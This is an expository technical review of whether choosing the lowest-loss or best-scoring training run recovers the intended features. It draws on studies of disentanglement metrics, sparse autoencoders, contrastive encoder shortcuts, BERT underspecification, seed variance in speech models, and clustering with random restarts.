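Another way to choose is to find a good setting where labels exist and reuse it where they don't. Locatello and colleagues simulated this 10,000 times. Each time, they took the method and penalty strength that scored best on one seed, metric and dataset, used them to train a model with a different seed, and compared that model with a randomly chosen one.

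| What changed between choosing and testing | Borrowed setting did at least as well as a random model |
|---|---|
| Seed only | 80.7% |
| Seed and metric | 62.6% |
| Seed and dataset | 59.3% |
| Seed, metric and dataset | 54.9% |

The success rate in the last row is barely above 50%, even with ties counted as successes. The first row is the most favourable case because it requires labels for the dataset of interest, yet a random model still won almost one time in five. Borrowing a setting from another dataset cannot remove the effect of the random seed, because there is no particular reason for a seed that works well on one dataset to work well on another.

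### Errors in the yardstick

All these results depend on the disentanglement metrics, which can be wrong. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested such metrics on artificial encoders whose quality they had fixed in advance. One metric, DCI disentanglement, gave a perfect score to an encoder that had lost nine of ten factors. Another, the mean correlation coefficient, reached 0.97 for an encoder that mixed the factors together, because the factors were strongly correlated.

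DCI disentanglement was one of the six metrics in Locatello and colleagues' study. An unreliable metric would weaken any correlation between loss and quality, so measurement error could partly explain why the pattern is missing. It probably doesn't explain all of it. Five of the six metrics agreed with one another at least mildly on every dataset, and strongly on some, so they were not measuring pure noise.

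### Choosing runs in recent work

Some researchers still report the lowest-loss seed. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026) tests a new penalty that encourages each learned variable to carry more information. Shi trained every model with ten seeds but, for each of two model families, reported only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. The paper cites Locatello and colleagues on the importance of seeds and lists this selection as a limitation, because it shows a model's best performance rather than what a user should expect.

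Shi's results also show how much the choice of metric matters. The table compares five versions of one method, trained on dSprites with the same seed. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

| Version | Reconstruction error | β-VAE metric | FactorVAE metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned penalty with lower bound | 28.5 | 0.512 | 0.845 |
| No new penalty | 29.7 | 0.508 | 0.847 |
| Penalty | 35.2 | 0.486 | 0.891 |
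| Tuned penalty | 40.4 | 0.475 | 0.868 |
| Penalty with lower bound | 46.2 | 0.417 | 0.880 |

The β-VAE metric ranks the five versions in the same order as reconstruction error. The FactorVAE metric nearly reverses that order, with a rank correlation of −0.7 between low error and high score. Choosing the lowest error therefore gives the best model by one measure of disentanglement and the worst by the other. Shi suggests that the β-VAE metric responds more to how much information the variables retain overall, which would explain why it follows reconstruction error here. But in Shi's other family, of three models, the one with the lowest error had the lowest score on the β-VAE metric. These comparisons involve a few different losses with one seed each, so they are only examples and don't estimate how the rule performs across seeds.

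Other researchers have stopped relying on unsupervised selection. In *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025) used the true factors to choose the settings for every method they compared, which they call "oracle validation". They tried many settings with one seed each, retrained the best three with three seeds, and trained the winner with ten. They reported the mean and standard deviation over those ten seeds, so they used the true factors to select settings but not individual runs.

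This gives a fairer picture of a typical run than reporting the best of ten. It does not help someone who has no labels, and Locatello and colleagues had advised against it because anyone who has labels could also use them in training, so the proper comparison would be with supervised methods. Ong and colleagues accept that unsupervised selection is unsolved. They aimed to compare what the methods can do, separately from the problem of choosing a run.

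They also give an example of why their own loss could not reliably choose among runs. Their method looks for variables linked by cause and effect. In one of their datasets, the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light determine the shadow. Suppose the length of the shadow is a function of the angle plus random noise. An encoder could output the angle and the noise instead of the angle and the length. The decoder could still redraw the picture, since the angle and the noise determine the length, and the two variables would be independent, as the loss requires. But the learned model would have no causal link between its variables.

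Ong and colleagues say that training tended to avoid such solutions, but their results on the pendulum data leave some doubt. The learned causal graphs differed from the true one by an average of 4.0 arrows. If the angle and the light each affect both the length and the position of the shadow, the true graph has four arrows, so a graph with no arrows would also be off by four.

### Sparse autoencoders

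Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same problem inside language models. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its activations. Researchers suspect that these lists are sums of many meaningful features, only a few of which are present at a time. An SAE is trained to recover the features without labels. In one typical set-up, it turns 2,304 activations into 32,768 numbers, called latents, of which about 100 are active for each word. Each latent has a direction in the space of activations, and the SAE rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. The set of directions is the SAE's dictionary.

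Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe two common ways to keep most latents inactive. A Top-K SAE keeps only the k largest latents and minimises the squared reconstruction error. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and adds a penalty on the total size of the latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

Here x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, aᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of latent i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

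The dictionary a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns can depend heavily on the seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

A small example shows how the wrong features can give a lower reconstruction error than the right ones. Suppose a language model has two features, sport and money, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Of its input texts, 40% are only about sport, 20% are only about money, and 40% are about both, with activations of (1, 1). We train a Top-K SAE with two latents, allowing one active latent per text and, for simplicity, no constant term in the reconstruction.

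The true dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A mixed dictionary keeps the sport direction but replaces the money direction with the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, which represents sport and money together. The table gives the squared error for each kind of text.

| Text | Share of texts | True dictionary | Mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport only, (1, 0) | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Both, (1, 1) | 40% | 1 | 0 |
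| Money only, (0, 1) | 20% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With only one active latent, the true dictionary must leave out either sport or money when a text contains both. The mixed dictionary reconstructs those texts exactly. It does worse on texts about money alone, where its best reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5), but these texts are less common. The mixed dictionary's average error is therefore a quarter of the true dictionary's.

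Allowing two active latents reverses the ranking. The true dictionary then has no error, while the mixed one still can't reconstruct texts about money alone, because that would require subtracting sport and latents can't be negative. The average text contains 1.4 features, so a limit of one was too strict. Users of real SAEs also have to choose how many active latents to allow, but they don't know how many features an average text contains.

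Restarts cannot fix this, because with one active latent the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. If the sport latent represents the texts that contain both features, moving its direction from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) lowers the average error from 0.4 to 0.328. So training will move away from the true dictionary even if it starts there.

The penalty in a ReLU SAE can have a similar effect even without a limit on the number of active latents. Suppose that money appears only in texts about sport, and that every direction has length 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every text perfectly. For a text about both topics, the true dictionary uses two latents of strength 1, a total of 2, while the mixed dictionary uses one latent of strength √2, or about 1.41. The mixed dictionary therefore has the lower loss when the penalty is small. Its sport latent is inactive whenever a text mentions money,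 so someone who used it to find texts about sport would miss those texts. Researchers call this failure feature absorption.

These examples prove that the wrong dictionary can have the lowest loss, but they don't show how often it does. That is hard to measure in a real language model because nobody knows the true features.

### Which variant wins on each seed?

When the true features are unknown, researchers compare SAEs by indirect scores. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of these scores. In one part of the audit, he compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct the activations from the first part of its list of latents as well as from the full list. The variants differ in n, the number of shortened lists used at each training step, which ranges from 1 to 4. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and ranked the variants separately for each seed,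 using 34 scores.

| Score | Best variant on the three seeds |
|---|---|
| Four core scores: squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity, share of latents in use | n = 1 every time |
| Accuracy of probes that use five latents, over 113 tasks | n = 2 every time |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) with 500 latents | n = 1 every time |
| Nine other scores | A different variant each time |

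If a researcher had trained each variant once and relied on one of the nine scores in the last row, the winner would have depended on the seed. A score that ranked the four variants at random would produce three different winners 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. So the nine are not evidence of anything unusual, as Chanin points out, but they fit with the other signs that these scores carry little information about the variants.

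Part of the disagreement comes from scoring rather than training. TPP switches off the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether the probe for that class degrades more than the others. When Chanin scored one fixed SAE five times, the standard deviation was 39% of the mean for TPP with ten latents and 0.2% for the probes with five latents.

If the rankings were random, the same variant would win on all three seeds for about two of the 34 scores, but Chanin found nine such scores. The four core scores ranked all four variants in the same order on every seed, so reconstruction quality evidently does differ consistently between the variants.

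### Why a stable winner can be wrong

Repeatability only shows that a score measures something consistently. The four core scores also overlap. On the same data, explained variance is squared error rescaled and reversed so that higher is better, and cosine similarity is closely related. Agreement among the four is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

n = 1 may also win on reconstruction because training with a larger n puts less emphasis on the full reconstruction, which is what the core scores measure. The loss sums the errors from the full list of latents and from each shortened list, so the full list is one of two terms with n = 1 but typically one of five with n = 4. If this is the explanation, n = 1 would win on every seed whether or not its latents were closer to the language model's real features.

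The other stable scores give more direct reasons for doubt. The core scores consistently favored n = 1, but n = 2 scored best on every seed with five-latent probes, and they can't both be the best SAE overall. TPP with 500 latents also ranked n = 1 first, but its value fell as training went on, which, taken at face value, implies that training makes an SAE worse.

A score can also be stable because it doesn't depend on part of the SAE. Chanin shuffled the directions in one SAE's dictionary, so that each latent had the wrong direction and the reconstruction no longer made sense. The accuracy of SAEBench's original probes fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, because they use only how strongly the latents activate.

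To test whether the scores track the right features, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and measured how closely each dictionary matched the known directions. The probe scores generally rose with the match, but spurious correlation removal (SCR) was less consistent. SCR measures how much switching off some latents reduces a probe's bias, such as a reliance on gender when predicting a profession. With ten latents switched off, its rank correlation with the match was 0.65, but with 500 it was −0.64, so picking the SAE with the highest score would tend to select a worse dictionary. Even with ten, a perfect SAE made from the known features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin did not report the same test for reconstruction error, so his results don't show whether a lower error meant a better match.

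Reconstruction error is also a weak basis for choosing among seeds of the same SAE, because it hardly varies between them. Chanin split the variance of each score into parts due to the variant, the seed and the stage of training. The seed accounted for almost none of the variance in squared error, but for 71% of the variance in the accuracy of single-latent probes. Three seeds are too few to estimate these shares precisely, but the contrast is large. Choosing the lowest-loss seed would therefore mean relying on a negligible difference in error, even though the seeds differ noticeably in how well single latents match the concepts the probes test. Several groups have instead proposed ranking runs by how well they agree with one another, which requires no labels.

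## Encoders and classifiers that match on loss but rely on different features

Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds can reach almost equal reconstruction errors but learn noticeably different latents. Researchers have found similar differences in image encoders, text classifiers, speech recognizers and language models. In some of these studies, models with about the same loss or test score rely on different features. In others, the model with the better score relies more on a shortcut.

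### A shortcut that both views share

Contrastive learning trains an image encoder without labels. A program makes two altered copies, or views, of each picture, for example by cropping it in two different ways, and the encoder turns every view into a vector of length 1. The encoder then has to match each view to its partner among views of other pictures, called negatives. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, analyse the usual loss for this task, InfoNCE. For one view with m negatives, it is

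loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the view's similarity to its partner and sᵢ its similarity to negative i. A similarity of 1 means identical vectors and 0 means vectors at right angles. The temperature τ sets how much the most similar negatives count.

The loss falls when partners get similar vectors and negatives get different ones, whichever feature the encoder uses. Suppose cropping leaves a picture's colour intact but cuts off part of its shape. An encoder that uses only colour then gives partners a similarity of 1, while one that uses only shape gives them 0.8. The table shows their losses with ten negatives and τ = 0.5, assuming negatives that differ in the feature an encoder uses have a similarity of 0.

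| Feature the encoder uses | Negatives differ in colour and shape | Negatives differ only in shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.86 | 2.40 |
| Shape | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Whether the colour encoder has the lower loss depends on the choice of negatives. With ordinary negatives it does, because both views share the colour exactly. When all the negatives have the same colour as the original picture, the eleven candidates have identical vectors, so the colour encoder can do no better than chance and its loss rises to log 11, or 2.40.

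Robinson and colleagues prove that encoders using different features can reach the same loss even without damage from cropping. They assume that several independent features determine each picture and that the values of each feature are spread evenly over a sphere. An encoder that outputs only the first feature gives both members of a positive pair the same vector and spreads the vectors for different pictures evenly over the sphere. With unlimited negatives, the loss depends only on these two properties, so this encoder reaches the lowest possible loss, as does one that outputs only the second feature. A user who wants the second feature could therefore end up with an encoder that minimizes the loss but has discarded that feature.

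They trained 33 encoders on synthetic pictures with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, then trained simple classifiers to predict each feature from each encoder's output. When an encoder had a lower loss, the classifiers tended to predict colour more accurately but shape and texture less accurately. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, lower loss also went with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the objects behind them.

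These encoders differed in temperature or in the difficulty of their negatives as well as in their seeds, so the experiment does not directly test random restarts. Robinson and colleagues also computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5 to make the values comparable, which may have favoured encoders trained near that temperature. They switched off the random colour changes that the standard recipe applies to each view, which would have corrupted one of the features under study. A user who knows that colour is a shortcut can leave these changes on so that paired views no longer share it.

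When the negatives were made harder to tell apart, the encoders represented shape and texture better but colour worse. Robinson and colleagues therefore altered the encoded vectors during training to weaken whichever features currently separated partners from negatives. This raised accuracy on a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes from 69.0% to 70.3%.

### Text, logos and people holding fish

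Widely used encoders have learned shortcuts of this kind from ordinary pictures. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced which parts of two pictures made an encoder treat them as similar.

PubMedCLIP is an encoder trained on a large collection of medical images. Kauffmann and colleagues used its output to train a classifier for COVID-19 on chest X-rays from two sources. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy overall, with the two classes weighted equally. It correctly classified every image from the first source, an older collection with no COVID-19 cases. On the second, more varied source, it labeled 40% of the X-rays from people without COVID-19 as positive. PubMedCLIP had treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because they carried similar written annotations.

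The general-purpose encoder CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. Two other encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the trucks themselves. But on pictures of fish, all three responded to the people in the pictures and hardly at all to the fish.

The training tasks help explain these differences. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and writing in a picture is often a good clue to its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins compare two crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both, like the colour in the example above.

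Relying on these clues lowered accuracy when they stopped being informative. Adding the logo to every truck picture reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Keeping only fish pictures with people in them, and rebalancing the classes, reduced accuracy from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins. Kauffmann and colleagues compared encoders trained with different losses, whose values are not comparable, so their results are neither a tie nor a reversal in loss. The results show that a well-trained encoder can depend on an artefact and still score well on a standard test.

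### A hundred copies of BERT

Training on labels does not remove the problem, because a shortcut can also predict the labels. In the best-known demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model from 2018, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 runs started from the same BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

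On the standard test, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on sentence pairs that break a shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other made of the same words. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

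The runs tie in accuracy, but McCoy and colleagues did not compare their losses. They suggest that the loss has many local minima that are equally attractive to such a model. Juneja and colleagues later found that the runs that handled these sentences and the runs that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). This supports the idea that the runs found different kinds of solution.

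Choosing a better seed would not have fixed every shortcut. No run scored above 4% at recognising that a passive sentence such as "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the general problem its usual name. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues extended the BERT experiment by training five copies of a larger BERT from scratch and fine-tuning each one 20 times. The rank correlation between scores on the standard test and scores on the shortcut-breaking sentences was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.27), so for those sentences, choosing the run with the best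 standard score would have been little or no better than choosing at random. It would have helped with misspelled sentences, where the correlation was about 0.4.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. They tested the models on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The models' performance varied more on the new camera, and the smaller sample was unlikely to be the whole reason (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities of disease for each of the four familiar cameras, so a hospital that tested them only on those cameras would have had no reason to prefer either. On the new camera, the reliability of their probabilities differed markedly.

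Small score differences between seeds can be mostly noise even when the data do not change. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT on a paraphrase task. The best 15% of runs on the validation set scored only 0.09% above average on the test set. Validation scores predicted test scores better for the larger BERT, whose runs differed much more in true quality. Choosing a run by its validation score works best when some runs have clearly failed.

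### Seeds in recent speech and language models

Newer models still depend on the seed. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech recognizer on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. They used six seeds and identical starting weights, so the seed affected little besides the order of the data and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. The models' word error rates varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers.

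The seed with the best score on audiobooks was the worst on Common Voice. This reversal is weak evidence, because even if the two scores were unrelated, the best of six seeds on one test would have a one-in-six chance of coming last on the other. The near-tie on audiobooks is the stronger finding, and it recurred in a version with eight billion parameters, where three seeds differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

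The seed also affected some groups of speakers more than others. In a second test collection, Black speakers had the highest error rate, and it varied by 4.68 points between seeds. Ginjala and colleagues compared the effects of the seed and the level of audio compression. The seed mattered more in 23 of 30 comparisons of fairness measures after training on 460 hours, but in only 6 of 30 after training on 960 hours of more varied recordings. More data therefore seems to help, but repeating the same data three times did not.

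A study of fake-speech detectors is less clear. In *Collapse, Not Invariance*, Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained one detector with eight versions of the loss, using three seeds for each. They tested it on five collections of recordings, four of them unrelated to the training data. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine speech.

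The standard deviation between seeds was typically 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the collection. The averages for the eight losses had a standard deviation of 1 to 6 points. Averages over three seeds would have a standard deviation of about 4 to 7 points even if all eight losses were equally good, so there is little sign that the choice of loss mattered. With the first seed, one version of the loss had an error of 30.7%, compared with 34.9% for the ordinary loss. With the second seed, the same version had an error of 57.5%, the worst of all 24 runs.

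However, these detectors' errors also varied widely on the familiar data, and four of the 24 runs had collapsed, giving nearly the same output for every recording. Lysikova and colleagues do not give validation scores for each seed, so their study shows neither a tie nor a reversal. A validation score might well have exposed some of the bad runs.

The seed can also affect safety. In one case from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning a small Llama model on the same data gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Some of this difference came from randomness in the model's answers, and every fine-tuned model was more harmful than the original, whatever the seed.

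### Pretraining runs with the same loss

Developers often compare language models by their pretraining loss, which measures their error in predicting text during the first stage of training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested how much this loss fails to capture. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest achievable loss, 3.196 for one dataset. They then measured how well a simple classifier could recover facts about the grammar from each model's internal representations.

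| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later use | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models are nearly tied. The third has the best possible loss but the worst accuracy, because it represents a sentence only by the correct probabilities for the missing words. The table therefore shows that a low loss doesn't guarantee useful representations. But Liu and colleagues constructed the third model on paper rather than training it, so the table isn't evidence that ordinary training tends to produce bad representations.

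Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to reach solutions that work better on later tasks than others with the same pretraining loss. Accuracy on those tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had stopped falling. They connect this to flatness, a measure of how little the loss rises when the model's weights change slightly. They prove that, under certain conditions, the noise in ordinary training moves a model that has already reached the lowest loss towards flatter solutions. In their experiments, flatter models had higher accuracy than others with the same loss.

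In one small example, the flattest solution is provably the useful one. The text consists of equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the model must fill in a hidden bracket. One network counts the brackets using two units, while another fits the answers with many random units that partly cancel out. Both have zero loss, but the counting solution is flatter and works on bracket strings that do not balance. It is less certain whether flatness identifies the better solution in large language models, because they don't reach the lowest achievable loss.

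*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) compares many more seeds. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models on statements about the distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities, each identified only by a code, without its coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, calculating angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The main test used examples that mixed cities from both regions.

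The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.41, so choosing a low-loss run would have helped somewhat on average, but it would rarely have found one of the best runs. Only 15 of the 278 models scored 30% or more. The tenth of models with the lowest loss contained two of them, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance, while the top tenth as ranked by a simple probe of the pretrained models contained seven.

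Most of the models also did well on the fine-tuning task when the examples came from a single region, with a median accuracy of 89%, whether or not they could handle mixed examples. So the good runs couldn't be reliably identified from either the pretraining loss or the ordinary test score.

Yang and Park then checked whether the models' internal maps of the cities were responsible. Supplying the true coordinates during training raised accuracy on mixed examples from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. They also trained two poor models to copy either the outputs or the internal activations of a good one. Copying the activations raised accuracy to 28% and 27%, but copying the outputs left it at about 7%. The task is artificial and the models are small, but this is unusually direct evidence that models with nearly the same loss can differ in a feature that matters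 later.

### When a better score does carry over

The argument for continuing to trust test scores is strong. D'Amour and colleagues cite work by Djolonga, Taori, Hendrycks and others which found that larger image models trained on more data usually do better on unfamiliar pictures, roughly in line with their improvement on ordinary ones. Their own results show the same pattern. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on many more pictures. The table gives the average accuracy of both models and the standard deviation across the ResNet-50 copies.

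| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT | Spread between ResNet-50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 52.0% | 0.2 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% | 2.4 points |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% | 0.7 points |

BiT is better on every test, so choosing the model with the higher ordinary accuracy is clearly right. This rule is much less useful for choosing a seed. Between the two models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy goes with about 3.5 extra points on pixelated pictures. The ordinary accuracies of the ResNet-50 seeds have a standard deviation of 0.11 points. At that ratio, this would produce a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on pixelated pictures. The actual standard deviation is 2.4 points, so most of the variation must come from something that ordinary accuracy does not measure.

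Even among runs that differ only in seed, accuracy on ordinary pictures sometimes helps predict accuracy on other kinds of pictures. For BiT, D'Amour and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.47 between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy on pictures of objects in unusual settings. None of the correlations between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy on corrupted ones was clearly different from zero.

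The general trend also has exceptions, where a better score requires the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks can reflect information that the rest of the photograph doesn't contain, so the model with the best possible test score has to use them. That model would do worse on unmarked skin, and more restarts or more data of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

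Retraining without the suspected shortcut can help distinguish this situation from a tie. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records and found that its predictions depended partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's health. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time stamps was just as accurate on ordinary test data, so the model did not need the time of day to reach that score. If accuracy had fallen, the user would have had to decide whether the lost information was a legitimate clue or a shortcut, because the test score could not have distinguished the two.

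## Clustering studies where the lowest loss finds the classes, and where it finds a confounder

Someone clustering unlabelled data has no test score for comparing runs, and often has only the loss. Whether the lowest-loss run is the right one depends on the data and on how much unwanted variation the method's designers had already removed.

### Digits, photographs and ciphers

Some of the clearest evidence for the lowest-loss rule comes from 100 runs that Monnier and colleagues trained on handwritten digits. Lower loss went with higher accuracy, apart from two outliers. The loss was the squared difference between each picture and the best-matching cluster image. The runs fell into a few distinct groups of similar accuracy. The paper plots these results but doesn't give a correlation.

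They also ran two versions of the method ten times each on several image datasets. The table shows the k-means version's accuracy, in percent, on some of these datasets.

| Pictures | Average of ten runs | Lowest-loss run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (10,000 test pictures) | 96.6 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Handwritten digits (USPS collection) | 86.4 | 89.8 | 96.4 |
| Faces of 20 people | 39.6 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
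| House numbers | 36.4 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| House numbers, with more weight on the centre | 44.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |

Across both versions and all the collections, the lowest-loss run beat the average in 12 of 14 comparisons and matched the best run in eight. In one of the two exceptions, it fell 0.1 points below the average. In the other, k-means on clothing pictures, it was the worst of the ten runs.

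Restarts helped most when training was unstable. In a variant that applied the transformations in a different order, ten runs averaged 27.5% accuracy, but the lowest-loss run reached 97.0%. Choosing the lowest-loss run was less dependable in three variants that left out a transformation or a training step, where that run was 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the average.

*SPICE* (Niu, Shan and Wang, 2021) used the rule on photographs. It trains an image encoder by contrastive learning, freezes it, and then trains ten small output layers, called clustering heads, from different starting points. It derives provisional labels from each head's most confident answers and from the similarities between encoded images. The loss is the head's error in predicting these labels, and *SPICE* keeps the head with the lowest loss. In the one comparison the paper plots, this head was almost as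 accurate as the best head chosen with the true labels. The paper gives no correlation either. The result is encouraging because a head could in principle have a low loss by being consistently wrong, since it helps produce the labels used to judge it.

In *Decipherment with a Million Random Restarts*, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein (2013) ran a much larger test on homophonic substitution ciphers, in which several symbols can stand for the same letter. They used a hidden Markov model, which treated the text as a chain of hidden letters that each produce one visible symbol. They fixed the probabilities of one letter following others in advance from English text, so the EM algorithm only had to learn which symbols each letter produces. They kept the run with the highest likelihood and measured the share of the text it deciphered correctly.

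One of their ciphers was a 408-symbol message from the Zodiac killer, which two amateurs had solved by hand in 1969. A single run deciphered 18% of it on average, and the best of 100 runs deciphered 90%. On a harder 340-symbol cipher that they constructed, only 90 of a million runs reached the group of solutions with the highest likelihood, so 100 restarts would reach it less than 1% of the time and 10,000 about 59% of the time. Those solutions were 74% accurate and rendered "beautiful" as "veautiful". The two most common groups of solutions were 42% and 59% accurate.

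Very small differences in likelihood were less informative. On the 408-symbol cipher, EM reached a log-likelihood of −1467.4 and 92% accuracy when it started from the true key. The best of a million random starts had a higher log-likelihood, −1466.5, but was 89% accurate. Choosing the run with the highest likelihood would therefore select the less accurate solution, though either text would be readable.

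### What the successes have in common

In all three studies, the wanted classes account for most of the variation the model can express, largely because the designers had dealt with other sources of variation. Monnier and colleagues let each cluster image shift, stretch and change colour to match a picture, so these differences add little to the loss. To test this, they gave the digits and their backgrounds random colours. Their method remained about 97% accurate, while three rival methods scored between 10% and 12%. Guessing would give 10%. For one of the rivals, they report the lowest-loss run of five, which was no better than the others.

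Monnier and colleagues needed several attempts to get the design right. On the house numbers, neighbouring digits at the edges spoiled the clusters until the team gave the centre more weight. A more flexible colour transformation allowed a single cluster image to contain different patterns in its red, green and blue channels. They also tried transforming the pictures to match the cluster images, instead of the other way round. The resulting clusters were useless, because the method learned black cluster images and matched them perfectly by turning every digit black.

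Niu and colleagues built in similar protection. Their encoder learns to ignore changes such as cropping, and their method assigns equal numbers of pictures to every cluster, so it can't put everything in one. They also froze the encoder while training the heads. Training both together lowered accuracy from 91% to 69% on photographs in ten classes.

For the ciphers, the highest-likelihood solution tends to be correct mainly because the letter patterns are fixed, and few keys other than the right one turn the symbols into anything like English. The approach fails if another assumption is wrong. Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein also tried a million restarts on the Zodiac killer's second cipher, reading its grid of 340 symbols row by row, and the highest-likelihood solution was nonsense. On 100 artificial ciphers of the same size, 10,000 restarts had given an average accuracy of 75%. They concluded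 that the message was probably not a homophonic cipher written in rows. Codebreakers solved it in 2020 and found that the symbols followed a diagonal order. The model could not express the correct text, so more restarts would not have found it.

### The same algorithm on parts of speech

Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, also trained a hidden Markov model with EM, but without fixing how the states follow one another. The model had to discover parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from unlabeled newspaper text. Johnson trained ten models with 50 states each, and each run took about two and a half days. When each state was matched to at most one part of speech, accuracy averaged 40% and ranged from 38% to 45%.

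The likelihood seems to be higher for the wrong kind of grouping. In the standard labels, six parts of speech cover more than 55% of the words, but EM used its states about equally often. This is probably because splitting a large class such as nouns into several smaller groups makes the words in each group easier to predict. Johnson raised accuracy to 47% by adding a preference for states that each produce few different words, and to 46% by reducing the number of states to 25.

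A 50-state model can represent any 25-state model, so its best possible likelihood is at least as high. Choosing between the two sizes by likelihood would therefore tend to favour the less accurate one. But this compares models of different sizes, and Johnson does not report whether, among the ten runs of each size, those with higher likelihood were more or less accurate. The conclusion also depends on how accuracy is measured. When several states could count as the same part of speech, the 50-state models scored 62% and the 25-state models 56%.

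Goldberg, Adler and Elhadad (2008) replied in *EM Can Find Pretty Good HMM POS-Taggers (When Given a Good Start)* that the starting point makes the difference. If so, effort may be better spent on finding a good start than on choosing among runs from bad ones.

Researchers had met the same difficulty when they tried to learn grammar from unlabelled text. According to *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, early results seemed to show that training almost always stopped at a local optimum with a linguistically implausible grammar. But poor search can't be the whole explanation, because *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction* describes an experiment in which training on raw text kept improving the model's predictions while its accuracy at grouping words into phrases stayed at about 37%.

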